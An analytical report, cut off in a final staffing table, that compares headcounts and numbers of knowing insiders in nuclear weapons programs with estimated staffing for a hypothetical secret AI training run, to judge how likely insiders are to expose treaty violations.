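# Workforce size and the risk of exposure by insiders in secret AI and nuclear weapons programs

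## What counts as exposure, and who counts as an insider

Secret weapons programs depend on the people who work on them to keep quiet, and some have not. In 1986, the technician Mordechai Vanunu revealed Israel's nuclear weapons program to a British newspaper. A state that agreed to limit AI training and then trained a large model in secret could be exposed in the same way. An AI program might employ far fewer people than a nuclear one, which could make it easier to keep secret. Whether it would be easier depends on how many people the program needs, how many of them know its purpose, how long they have to keep the secret, and how willing each of them is to talk.

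The treaty in the question is hypothetical. By late 2026 the United States and China had agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Both governments had also promised that humans would stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Neither agreement limits AI training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft of what such a limit could look like. It would ban training that takes more than 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for training from 10^22 operations up to that limit, and forbid anyone to keep more than a small cluster of AI chips outside monitored buildings. Scher and colleagues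 concede that the political will for it does not exist.

### What each program has to make

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Specialized chips pass huge amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, and correct those numbers repeatedly until the network performs well. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes large-scale use of AI chips to mean thousands of them running for multiple months. The chips sit in an AI data center, a building or campus with a large power supply and a lot of cooling equipment.

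An H100, a data-center chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs around 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might make good use of half of them. At that rate, 200 H100s would cross the draft treaty's threshold of 10^24 operations in about four months, and 5,000 would exceed it about twentyfold in a hundred days. A violation can therefore be quite small, though most people worry more about a secret program of the larger size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites reliably find sites of 10 megawatts and up, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and might miss anything smaller. They might therefore miss even the 5,000-chip site, which is one reason to care about the people inside it.

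A nuclear weapons program must make fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, before it can build a weapon. Uranium requires an enrichment plant, while plutonium requires a reactor and a chemical plant to separate it from the spent fuel. Building the weapon takes physicists to design it and explosives engineers to make the charges that set off the chain reaction. All of this is heavy industry, and the workers who build and run the plants see much of it.

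An AI program has less to build than a nuclear weapons program. It needs chips, a building, power, data and code. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) judges AI research harder to detect than past weapons programs because chips and data centers are its only inputs with much physical footprint. But people still have to order the chips, wire the building, write the training code and test the resulting model, and someone in government has to approve the money.

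Who counts as an insider in a secret AI program depends on whether the state hides the data center or runs a forbidden job in one that is publicly known. Baker and colleagues treat these as separate things to check. In the second case, the builders and neighbors have no secret to reveal, so only people who know what the chips are computing can expose the program.

### Suspicion, discovery and usable evidence

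A secret program can be exposed to different degrees, though people often say only that it "came out." Outsiders may have only a suspicion, based on signs that could also have an innocent explanation, such as a warehouse that draws too much power or researchers who stop publishing. Suspicion of this sort arises easily. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of them have no known owner. Hidden facilities could be using some of these chips, but the estimate gives an inspector no evidence about any particular country.

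From here on, "exposure" means discovery, the point at which an outside government, an inspectorate or the public learns that the secret program exists. Official vocabulary is looser. The Intelligence Community Staff's *Glossary of Intelligence Terms and Definitions* (1989), which the US agencies compiled for their own use, applies "compromise" to both known and suspected exposures of classified information. Its entry for "detection" is closer to the meaning used here. It notes that in general usage the word implies both that an indication exists and that somebody has recognized it and interpreted it correctly.

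Under this definition, a program counts as exposed even if a foreign intelligence agency learns of it and keeps quiet, so the public record of exposures is probably incomplete. The definition also excludes complaints to a boss, and such internal reports are common. Beri and Baker (2026) found in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* that half of the whistleblowers they studied first reported to someone inside their own organization.

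Discovering a secret program is easier than getting evidence good enough to act on. A government that wants an inspection, or sanctions that other countries will join, has to persuade people who cannot see its sources. For secret nuclear facilities, according to Baker (2023) in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, national intelligence agencies volunteer tips to international inspectors, who settle on a suspect site and then investigate it. A tip that counts as discovery for the agency may give the inspectors only grounds for suspicion. An earlier version of the system concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections.

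An insider's disclosure can count as exposure without proving the violation itself. A state with something to hide may refuse to let inspectors in, but Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can make refusal itself a violation and presume the worst from it, as happens in nuclear nonproliferation. Under such a rule, an insider would only have to supply enough information to justify the request for an inspection. Some insiders can supply much more. Documents or photographs may give outsiders usable evidence in an afternoon, even if they had suspected nothing before, which is hard to imagine from a satellite. If an insider brings only a story, outsiders still have to work out whether it is true.

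### How the secret gets out

A defector leaves the state's control and tells outsiders what they know. The Intelligence Community Staff also counted people already abroad who refuse to go home as defectors, so the term covers a researcher who stays on after a foreign conference as well as one who secretly crosses a border. A drawback for outsiders is that the state notices the defector's absence and may have time to move equipment or prepare a cover story.

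A whistleblower is an insider who deliberately reports a violation, with or without fleeing. The labels overlap, since an engineer who flees in order to report a banned training run is both. Whistleblowing requires the insider to know that there is a violation, and in AI they may not. An engineer may know that they are training a very large model but assume that the government has declared it to the inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest that whistleblower programs should let employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has claimed, which would address this problem.

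A recruited source secretly passes information to a foreign intelligence service while staying in place. A U.S. Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies in the 1970s listed this practice in its glossary under "penetration", the recruiting or planting of agents inside a target organization. The state running the secret program may not find out that the secret has been lost. The foreign service has good reason not to publish what it knows, because doing so could identify the source. Recruited sources can therefore help a foreign service discover a secret program, but their information is awkward to use as evidence.

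Insiders can also expose a program through careless talk, without deciding to reveal anything. In the same U.S. Senate glossary, an informant may provide information "wittingly or unwittingly", and "elicitation" is drawing facts out of someone in a conversation without disclosing its purpose. Analysts at RAND, a US research organization, warn that ideas about AI algorithms can leak through conversations and visible screens. They are concerned with the theft of technical ideas, but a project's existence is surely easier to let slip than the details of an algorithm.

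Exposure doesn't require an insider. A foreign intelligence service can learn the secret by breaking into the program's computers, and a patient outsider can learn it too. However, at least 90% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample worked for the organization they reported. The two clear exceptions were Harry Markopolos, who worked out from the numbers that Bernard Madoff's fund was a fraud, and Erin Brockovich, who investigated polluted water for a law firm.

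### Headcount and the people who know

A program's headcount is the number of people whose work it needs, whether or not they know its purpose. Witting insiders are the people inside the program who know enough of its purpose to reveal what it is. A hypothetical site with a headcount of 1,000 might have 50 witting insiders. The other 950 people guard the gate, maintain the cooling, run the canteen or write pieces of software that would look the same in a legal project.

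Compartmentalization, which US agencies call "compartmentation", keeps the second number at 50 by giving each worker only the information their own task needs. The Intelligence Community Staff defines one sense of the term as running an organization so that people in one component learn about another only as far as their assigned duties require.

A program's headcount includes people who work off site or have already left. Suppose a site has 1,000 workers, 50 of whom know its purpose. Another 200 contractors poured the foundations and left without knowing what they were for, and ten finance ministry officials approved the budget knowing what it would buy. The headcount is then 1,210, and there are 60 witting insiders. Published figures for secret programs vary a lot in whom they include, so it helps to check what each one covers. The figure of nearly 129,000 for the Manhattan Project, the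 American program that built the first atomic bombs, includes administrators, soldiers and construction workers, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. For an AI program, the useful division is between the core team of researchers and engineers who design and run the training and the support workforce of builders, technicians, guards, suppliers, administrators and officials.

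The risk of exposure seems to depend mostly on the number of witting insiders. Beri and Baker recorded whether each whistleblower had "complete" knowledge of the wrongdoing, meaning its general scope and nature but not every detail. At least 90% of their cases met this standard, which is close to the definition of a witting insider. That figure probably overstates the importance of witting insiders, though, because Beri and Baker drew their cases from public lists of well-known whistleblowers whose reports had got through. Someone who knew only part of the story and whose report had no effect would be unlikely to appear on such a list.

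The 950 workers who have not been told about the program can still help expose it. An electrician can report how much power the site draws, and a purchasing clerk can report how many chips arrived. Neither report exposes the program alone, but an analyst who has both is much closer to identifying it. The figure of 50 also includes only the people the state has told. A technician who spends months installing thousands of AI chips in an unmarked building may guess its purpose and still not be counted.

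### The premise of checking through people

Personnel-based verification means checking compliance with an agreement through people. It relies on what Baker and colleagues call "the difficulty of having large groups of people collude without disclosures or leaks." Inspectors and governments would look for those leaks through whistleblower programs, interviews in which staff might accidentally reveal a violation, and national intelligence work, which includes hacking and intercepted messages as well as human sources.

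These methods are appealing partly because they are mostly ready to use. The technical alternatives, such as security features inside AI chips or devices that monitor the chips from outside, still need research. People who help cheat the technical devices can also expose the cheating. Concealment also tends to require more people. Baker and colleagues imagine a state that puts a data center underwater to hide it from satellites and has to hire one of the few companies with experience building them. They expect that a bunker or a disguised factory, though less exotic, would also take more accomplices than building in the open.

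The paper calls the reliability of personnel-based methods unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. It is also unclear what "large" means in the premise. By the paper's count of published contributor lists, large-scale AI development typically involves hundreds of people, which is a lot for a conspiracy but very few for a nuclear weapons program.

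If detection relies on large groups leaking, a state can try to use a small one. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility that a violator might involve only a few people, vet them well and keep them under surveillance. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller facilities also employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Satellites are worst at detecting small facilities, so insider exposure and satellite detection may weaken together, which would make one a less reliable backup for the other.

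Automation could shrink the group further. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. He notes that these systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. But he adds that monitoring them intensively would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people that way, so the change would not entirely favor the violator. Even if AI can do all the engineering, Baker and colleagues expect programs to still include leaders, staff who build and maintain the data centers, and people who oversee how the AI is used.

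It matters which people AI systems replace. At the invented site, AI systems that took over the core team's work would mostly replace people among the 50 who know the secret. The guards and cooling technicians, who don't know it, would remain. The leaders and overseers would know everything, but a program might not need many of them.

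## How many people worked on nuclear weapons programs, and how many knew

Published headcounts for nuclear weapons programs range from about 70 people to about half a million. Part of this range reflects real differences in size, since a country that wants a handful of bombs needs far fewer people than one trying to finish during a world war. The rest comes from differences in who is counted. A figure may cover a single site or everyone a program ever hired, and some figures leave out the plants that make the fissile material, where most of the work is done.

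### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project has unusually good records because the US Army compiled a then-secret history of it, with a volume on personnel. The project existed mostly on paper in late 1942. Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, as the historian Wellerstein (2013) shows in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* This count covers contractors' employees, which may be why it is slightly lower than the figure of nearly 129,000 that includes soldiers.

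Peak employment leaves out people who had already quit or had not yet arrived. By the end of 1946, the Manhattan Project had made about 610,000 hires and had more than 560,000 departures. Some of the hires were probably people coming back, so the number of individuals would be lower. The records do not directly show how many people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, so Wellerstein estimated it. He found that a replacement rate of about 17% a month came close to reproducing the total number of hires. He then subtracted those who joined after August 1945, which left about 485,000 people. He rounds this to half a million, or one in every 250 Americans.

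The National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* gives a similar figure of more than 500,000 people over five years. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *More About Our Profiles*, no single document lists everyone who worked on the project, so nobody can check either estimate against a complete list of names.

The total is almost four times the peak because people kept leaving. In an average month, Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, lost 20% of its construction workers, and Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, lost 17%. Oak Ridge also lost 6.6% of its plant operators a month. If those rates were steady, a typical construction worker at Hanford stayed about five months and an Oak Ridge operator about fifteen. At Hanford, three construction workers resigned for every one who was fired. Illness was the most common reason for resigning, but others had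 found another job, disliked the conditions or joined the military.

A secret program that hires this way soon has more former workers than current ones. Former workers still know what they knew when they left, but the program can no longer watch them as closely.

### Five smaller programs

Israel made its plutonium at the Negev Nuclear Research Center, near the desert town of Dimona. The usual figure of 2,700 employees comes from the summary of Vanunu's account in the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website. It covers the whole site, including the reactor, but not the people who designed and assembled the weapons, because they worked elsewhere. The number changed over time. Vanunu and 180 other workers lost their jobs in a cost-cutting drive, according to *Revealed* (Hounam 1986), the *Sunday Times* report based on his evidence.

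Vanunu had worked in Machon 2, the building where Israel separated plutonium from spent fuel and made weapon parts. He said it has two floors above ground and six below, an account Glaser and Miller examine in *Estimating Plutonium Production at Israel's Dimona Reactor*. The usual estimate of its staff is about 150, which is less well documented than the total for the site.

South Africa had built six bombs by the time it canceled its program in 1989. The University of Pretoria's *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (2007) puts the workforce at about 70 in the early 1980s and about 230 in 1989, and estimates that about 400 people were directly involved over the program's lifetime. A history from the Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, gives about 100 for the early 1980s and about 300 for 1989. In both accounts,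 about half of the 1989 staff worked directly on the weapons.

That disagreement matters less than the Pretoria study's exclusion of indirectly involved workers at the atomic energy and uranium enrichment corporations and at Armscor, the state arms company. Its count therefore omits workers at the plant that made the uranium.

The standard estimate for Iraq's program before the 1991 Gulf War is 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. It comes from Davis and Kay's *Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program*, which based it on the inspections that the United Nations imposed after the war. The same numbers appear elsewhere, but they do not seem to come from independent sources. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* attributes them to Kay's testimony to the US Senate in October 1991, only eight months after the ceasefire. Such an early estimate by an inspector is much weaker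 evidence than the Manhattan Project's employment records.

No public headcount seems to exist for the AMAD plan, the nuclear weapons program that Iran ran until 2003. Israeli agents removed part of the program's archive from a Tehran warehouse in 2018, and Iran denies that the documents are genuine. Arnold, Bunn and colleagues found the material convincing in *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (2019). They describe a program that drew on the Defense Ministry, the atomic energy organization, the defense industry and the Revolutionary Guard, with help from more than a dozen foreign experts. Israeli officials told them that about 70% of the staff later moved to a successor organization, but this percentage can't be converted into a headcount without a total.

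There is no reliable count of how many people worked on Syria's reactor at Al Kibar. Israel bombed it in 2007, before it had started up, and US officials said in 2008 that North Korea had helped build it.

None of these sources counts the insiders who knew about the weapons program, so the last column of the table is a rough estimate based on who worked where and what they could see.

| Program | Headcount | Date | What the figure includes | Best estimate of witting insiders |
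|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak | 125,310 | June 1944 | Contractors' employees at all sites | A few thousand at most |
| Manhattan Project, cumulative | About 485,000 | 1942 to August 1945 | All hires, with some people probably appearing twice | Somewhat more than at the peak; no count exists |
| Israel, Dimona | 2,700 | Mid-1980s | Everyone at the site, but not the weapon designers | About 150 in Machon 2, plus an unknown number elsewhere |
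| South Africa | 230 according to the University of Pretoria; 300 according to the Institute for Science and International Security | 1989 | Weapon builders, administrators and guards, but not the enrichment plant | 115 to 300, plus officials and some enrichment staff |
| South Africa, cumulative | About 400 | 1970 to 1993 | People directly involved in the program | Most of the 400, plus officials |
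| Iraq | About 27,000 | 1981 to 1991 | Scientists and workers on the nuclear program | No good basis for a number |
| Iran, AMAD plan | No figure | Until 2003 | Not applicable | Unknown, but it includes senior politicians |
| Syria, Al Kibar | No figure | Until 2007 | Not applicable | Unknown |

The Manhattan Project's peak headcount was more than 400 times that of South Africa's program in 1989, but if the estimates in the last column are roughly right, only perhaps 10 or 20 times as many people knew the secret. Headcount is therefore a poor guide to how many insiders knew the secret. At least half of the people counted in South Africa knew what they were making, compared with perhaps 2% in the Manhattan Project.

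### Which stages need the most people

The Manhattan Project's three main sites did different jobs, so its employment records show roughly how much labor each job took. Oak Ridge enriched uranium, Hanford made plutonium in reactors and separated it from the spent fuel, and Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the bombs. Wellerstein's chart shows a couple of thousand people at most at Los Alamos and the operations connected with it, less than 2% of the project's peak workforce.

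Construction took a large share of the labor early on and peaked in early 1944. After that, most of the work was running the plants. Oak Ridge needed far more operators than Hanford, partly because it enriched uranium while Hanford made plutonium. The two main kinds of uranium atom are chemically almost identical and differ in weight by only about 1%, so an enrichment plant has to repeat a very slight separation many times. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so chemists can dissolve the spent fuel and extract the plutonium, though they have to work behind heavy shielding.

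Mining uranium ore takes labor, but a weapons program can often rely on outside miners. Israel recovered about 10 tons of uranium a year from phosphate mining, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, far less than it needed. It bought at least 200 tons on the world market under an alias and got about 600 tons from South Africa. The miners did not need to know where the uranium was going. Iran's AMAD plan was more self-sufficient, with its own mine and uranium processing project, separate from the civilian program that inspectors were watching. Self-sufficiency makes a program harder to trace through its suppliers but requires more workers.

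Designing and assembling nuclear weapons takes few people. In the early 1970s, South Africa had only three engineers working on the ballistics of its bomb and the theory of a more advanced one, according to the official who probably led the effort. A decade later, about 20 people out of a staff of 100 built the devices, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. Another 20 were directly involved in other ways, and the remaining 60 worked in administrative support and security.

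Keeping a nuclear weapons program secret takes extra work. South Africa's bomb-makers had to manufacture many parts themselves because ordering them from outside could have revealed the program. They also sent their nuclear waste out at night. Manhattan Project security officers had to screen huge numbers of applicants for Oak Ridge and Hanford, and they turned many away.

A weapon design team is the closest nuclear equivalent to the core team of an AI training run. Comparing an AI core team with all 125,310 people in the Manhattan Project would make the AI program look far smaller than it is, because most of those people built or ran plants. A fairer comparison would be between the two technical teams or between the two programs' full workforces.

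### What the workers knew

Most people in the Manhattan Project did not know that they were helping to make a bomb. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Spotlight* says that only officials and top scientists on the project understood its true nature. Bill Wilcox, who worked at Oak Ridge, recalled asking in his job interview what he would be working on. The interviewer told him only that it was secret.

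Compartmentalization was easier at the plants than at Los Alamos. An operator at Oak Ridge could keep the readings on a control panel within range without knowing that the machine was separating uranium, and a construction worker could pour concrete to a drawing. Someone calculating how a bomb would explode had to know much more. Therefore, probably a few thousand people at most knew the project's purpose. Los Alamos employed no more than a couple of thousand people, some in support jobs, and a limited number of officials and senior scientists elsewhere also knew.

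Even so, scientific work can have a cover story. When Iran scaled down the AMAD plan in 2003, its leaders divided the remaining research into overt and covert parts. Arnold and colleagues give the example of better neutron measurement, which Iran could pursue openly because it also has civilian uses. A physicist on such a project might contribute to a weapon without knowing it. In *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, the Institute for Science and International Security infers from the secrecy of Iran's program that only a few people in it probably had full knowledge of its most sensitive recent work. However, someone could be a witting insider while knowing much less than that.

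Vanunu did not know everything about Israel's program either. Compartmentalization kept him out of the parts of Dimona where Israel was supposedly enriching uranium, and Glaser and Miller note that he could give no details about them. He could still report that the work was going on, and he knew more than enough to expose the program.

An operator at Oak Ridge who didn't know what the plant was for could still have told a friend that it was huge and guarded, used a lot of electricity, and seemed to produce hardly anything. A foreign physicist who already suspected that the Americans were working on a bomb might have found this very useful.

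From September 1943, the Army investigated more than 1,500 cases of "loose talk" or leaked information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. Most of the disclosures seem to have been accidental. In one case, several Protestant ministers in the South mentioned the energy in uranium 235 in their sermons. Investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless. Listeners without the investigators' background would have had little reason to connect uranium 235 with a weapons project.

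South Africa relied more on restricting physical access. Its main weapons plant, the Kentron Circle building, stood deep inside a vehicle-testing site, behind a turn-off marked "Workshop", and only people in the program could enter. They all needed top secret clearance, which was open only to native-born South Africans with no other citizenship. In 1972 and 1973, a small team also worked in secret in a laboratory at a state propellant and explosives plant, and an Armscor official later doubted that the plant's managers knew what the team was doing.

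The enrichment plant was too big for this approach. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, so many people and organizations had learned of the enrichment project by about 1970 that the government decided it could no longer keep the project hidden. It announced the plant and said the uranium was for commercial use. Workers could then talk about where they worked without revealing the secret, as long as they believed the official explanation or kept their doubts to themselves. A state that runs a forbidden training job in a publicly known data center would be doing much the same thing.

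### How small a program can be

The nuclear weapons programs at Dimona and in Iraq each involved thousands of people, and the Manhattan Project involved far more. Wellerstein has seen estimates of about 600,000 for the Soviet program. In South Africa, only about 400 people did the weapons work over two decades. The full headcount was higher because the enrichment plant also needed staff, but neither of the South African sources gives the total.

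South Africa needed so few people partly because its aims were modest. At its peak, the program could make one or two weapons a year. It chose a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another and is the simplest kind to design. The enrichment plant could have made enough uranium for roughly one such bomb a year, but it made less because it was also producing reactor fuel.

The program was also slow. Research on nuclear explosives began in 1971, and the country did not have enough enriched uranium for a device until the second half of 1979. The United States went from plans to finished bombs in less than three years, and it pursued uranium and plutonium at the same time because nobody knew which would work first. A state that works more slowly can employ fewer people, but each of them has to keep the secret for longer.

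Foreign help can shrink the domestic workforce further. France built Dimona's reactor and plutonium plant, so Israel did not have to develop either from scratch. Iran obtained foreign weapon designs and adapted them. Al Kibar may be the most extreme of the six cases, since North Korea could draw on its existing plutonium program to help Syria. Syria might have needed only builders, guards and a small technical staff for the reactor, but without a headcount this is a guess. Even with a finished reactor, Syria would still have needed a plant to separate the plutonium and people to turn it into a bomb.

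Help from abroad does less to reduce the total headcount, which includes the French engineers who worked on Dimona and the North Koreans who worked on Al Kibar. The state with the secret has little control over these foreign workers once they go home. Glaser and Miller name a French book, Pierre Péan's *Les Deux Bombes*, as the main public source on France's help with Dimona. It came out in 1982, four years before Vanunu spoke to the *Sunday Times*.

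## How many people a secret AI training program would need

A secret AI training program of moderate size would probably need about 400 people if it used an existing data center and about 1,000 if it had to build one. In either case, roughly 200 to 400 people would know the program's purpose. AI companies publish lists of the people who made their models, which provide decent evidence about the size of core teams. The lists mostly leave out support workers, so that part of the estimate is largely guesswork.

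### The core team

Companies usually release a technical report with a large AI model, and many of these reports name the people who worked on the model. Baker and colleagues counted the names for three models from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta credited 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. Each company also named a smaller group of core contributors, but the companies defined "core" differently.

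Newer models are far more capable than those, but some of the teams that built them are no larger. The Chinese company DeepSeek credited 318 people in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its report on a pair of models. Of these, 270 worked in research and engineering and 48 in business and compliance.

The larger of the two models would be a serious violation of the draft treaty. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each parameter in use. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, and tokens are the words and pieces of words the model learns from. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model uses 49 billion parameters for each token and learned from 33 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about

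6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 10^25 operations.

This is ten times the treaty's limit of 10^24 and about half of what the 5,000-chip site described earlier could do in a hundred days. So a core team of about 300 is enough for a large violation, at least if it has DeepSeek's experience.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, had about 300 employees around the time of its Kimi K2.5 model, according to KrASIA's *Moonshot AI sees overseas revenue surge as Kimi K2.5 gains traction abroad*. In July 2026 it released the weights of Kimi K3, a much larger model with 2.8 trillion parameters (Lv 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). On many benchmarks, K3 scored just behind the leading American models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Moonshot may have hired more people before it finished K3,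 but the 300 presumably included people who sell and support its products, so the core team was probably smaller than the company.

The shortest contributor lists come from South Korea. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (Cheon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) lists 60 people, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026), on the next model, lists 43. Of those 43, 18 worked on the model itself, 20 on data, two on computing infrastructure and three on business and compliance. Since the list includes only two infrastructure people, others probably ran the machines. The South Korean government supported the work, so some officials knew about it too.

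| Model | Date | People listed | Narrower group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023–24 | 287 | 85 core contributors |
| Llama 3 | 2023–24 | 529 | 222 core contributors |
| Gemini | 2023–24 | 1,254 | 712 core contributors |
| A.X K1 | January 2026 | 60 | 25 core contributors |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | 318 | 270 in research and engineering |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | 43 | 40 in model, data and infrastructure work |
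| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | About 590 | About 465 in research and engineering |

Team size doesn't closely follow the size of the training run. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists almost twice as many people as were listed for the larger V4 model, although by the same rule of thumb its model took less than half as much computation. A growing company can put more people on a smaller job, so the length of a list is better evidence that this many people were enough than that this many were necessary.

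A much smaller group may have most of the experience. The Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, found that the pool of authors on DeepSeek's papers grew from 223 to 356 in a year. Only 31 people appeared on all seven of the papers it examined, and the size of this group held steady. This does not show that 31 people could have done the work alone, but a state that wanted to keep its core team small might start with a group like this and add others only as needed.

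Finding a few hundred suitable people could be difficult. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to advance the most capable AI systems. A core team of 270 would be nearly 3% of a pool of 10,000, many of whom live in other countries. A program that only repeated published methods could recruit more widely.

### Who the lists leave out, and who a secret program could do without

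Baker and colleagues warn that contributor lists probably exclude many people who could report a violation, such as the staff who build and maintain data centers, suppliers' employees, and the developer's own product staff. For example, the count of 287 from the GPT-4 list does not include Microsoft's employees, although OpenAI thanked Microsoft's cloud computing business for designing and managing the infrastructure.

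Author lists can also omit people much closer to the model. DeepSeek's first paper had 86 authors, according to Zegart and Johnston in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek*. The company named another 53 people as contributors but not authors. Of these, 36 were data annotators, who label or write examples for the model to learn from, and the rest worked in business, compliance and design. DeepSeek later credited 40 of the 53 as authors on at least one other paper.

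The categories have changed from report to report. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) listed data annotators as a separate group, but the V4 list does not. At least two of the annotators' names reappear under business and compliance in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, which may explain some of that group's growth from 48 people to about 126. At least six people listed under research and engineering for V4 also appear under business and compliance in the later report. A difference of 20 or 30 people between two lists is therefore weak evidence of a real change in staffing.

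A paper can also omit the names of testers. *DeepSeek-V4* thanks one tester by name and mentions "other testers" without giving their number. A tester may know little about the training run but would at least know that a new model exists, which could be enough to expose a program whose existence is secret.

Other features of the lists make the core team look larger than a secret program would need. Someone who spent two weeks fixing software may appear beside someone who worked on the model for a year. Commercial companies also do work that a secret program could skip. Much of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes ways to reduce the memory and computation needed to serve the model to users. A government that wanted a model for a few hundred of its own analysts would have less need for these savings, and it wouldn't need a sales team.

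A program that only aims to match an existing model could probably also do without many of the researchers who look for new methods, because it can use published ones. DeepSeek reports that it changed the data but introduced no new algorithms in the later stages of training V4.1-Flash, when the model learns to reason and carry out tasks. The program would still need skilled engineers, because large training runs fail in ways that published methods don't cover.

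Former employees complicate the count further. KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures* counts ten people who had already left among the V4 contributors. At least five key researchers had gone to other companies, including Tencent and ByteDance, since the second half of 2025. The V4.1-Flash list marks nine other people as having left. Estimates of the risk of exposure have to include former employees, because they still know what they worked on, although an estimate of how many people it takes to train a model might leave them out.

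The South Korean lists show the same effect over a shorter period. A.X K1 had 60 contributors and A.X K2 had 43, but only 35 people appear on both lists, so the two models involved 68 people in total. If both models had been secret, the number of people who knew about them would have grown between January and August even though the listed team got smaller.

### The support workforce

The support workforce depends on what the state is hiding. For undeclared computing at a known data center, Baker and colleagues list researchers and engineers, officials who order or coordinate the violation, staff who deceive the monitoring system, and people who manage the computing cluster. For a hidden data center, they add construction and operations staff, suppliers, people who design and install the cluster, and finance, procurement and legal staff. They give no numbers for these roles.

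The numbers below are assumptions for the earlier example of a site with 5,000 H100s, which would need about five megawatts. The site would be far smaller than the largest commercial AI data centers, so their construction crews and permanent staff would be a poor guide to how many people it would need.

*Officials and senior managers.* Someone has to decide to break the treaty, find the money and choose who will run the program. A program at an existing site might involve 20 officials and executives. A new site also needs land and a power connection, which involve more parts of the government, so 30 seems a reasonable guess. Nearly all of these people would have to know the purpose, although a minister who approves a large secret budget might prefer not to know the details.

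*Staff who deceive inspectors.* Under a treaty with serious monitoring, the state would have to invent innocent explanations for what inspectors saw. This might take ten people, who would almost certainly need to know what they were hiding.

*Cluster designers, installers and managers.* At an existing data center, where the chips and cables are already in place, perhaps ten people would manage the cluster and see which jobs are using it. A new site also needs people to design and assemble the cluster. H100s usually come eight to a server, so 5,000 of them would fill 625 servers. If two people can install and test two servers a day, ten pairs would finish in about six weeks. A new site would then need 40 people in total, made up of 20 installers and 20 designers and managers.

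*Operations and security.* A guard post staffed around the clock needs cover for 168 hours a week. After holidays and sick leave, one person covers about 35 hours, so each post needs about five people. Four guard posts and four technician posts would need 40 people. Another 20 might work ordinary hours on cooling, electrical maintenance and management, for a total of 60.

*Finance, procurement and legal staff.* A program that uses an existing site still has to pay salaries and explain the cost of the computing, and 20 people might be enough for that. Building a site involves far more contracts, so 40 is more plausible. Many of these people could process an invoice without learning what the purchase was for.

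*Suppliers.* It is hard to know where to stop counting suppliers, but a useful headcount includes only the people who handle the program's own orders, such as a chip dealer's sales staff and the power company's engineers. It leaves out workers at the factories that make the chips. Baker and colleagues put TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, at around 100,000 employees, and almost none of them would know where a particular chip ended up. This estimate assumes that 100 people would handle orders for a new site. An existing site might not need to order anything new.

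*Builders.* Suppose the building and its power and cooling equipment cost $10 million per megawatt, or $50 million for the whole site. If 40% of that pays for labor on the site and one worker costs $100,000 a year, construction takes 200 worker-years. A crew of 200 could finish in a year. But electricians arrive as the concrete crews leave, and people quit, so more than 200 individuals would work there. If builders stay about five months on average, as they seem to have done at Hanford, the total is

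200 × 12 ÷ 5 = 480 people.

Rounding up gives 500. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, especially in a country with lower wages and less machinery.

### Two worked totals

The table combines these guesses. It uses DeepSeek-V4's 270 researchers and engineers as the size of the core team because that model is recent and the 5,000-chip site could train one like it.

| Role | Existing data center | Witting insiders | New data center | Witting insiders |
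|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core team | 270 | 135–270 | 270 | 135–270 |
| Officials and senior managers | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Staff who deceive inspectors | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cluster designers, installers and managers | 10 | 10 | 40 | 20–40 |
| Operations and security | 60 | 0–10 | 60 | 0–20 |
| Finance, procurement and legal | 20 | 5–10 | 40 | 10–20 |
| Suppliers | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0–10 |
| Builders | 0 | 0 | 500 | 0–10 |
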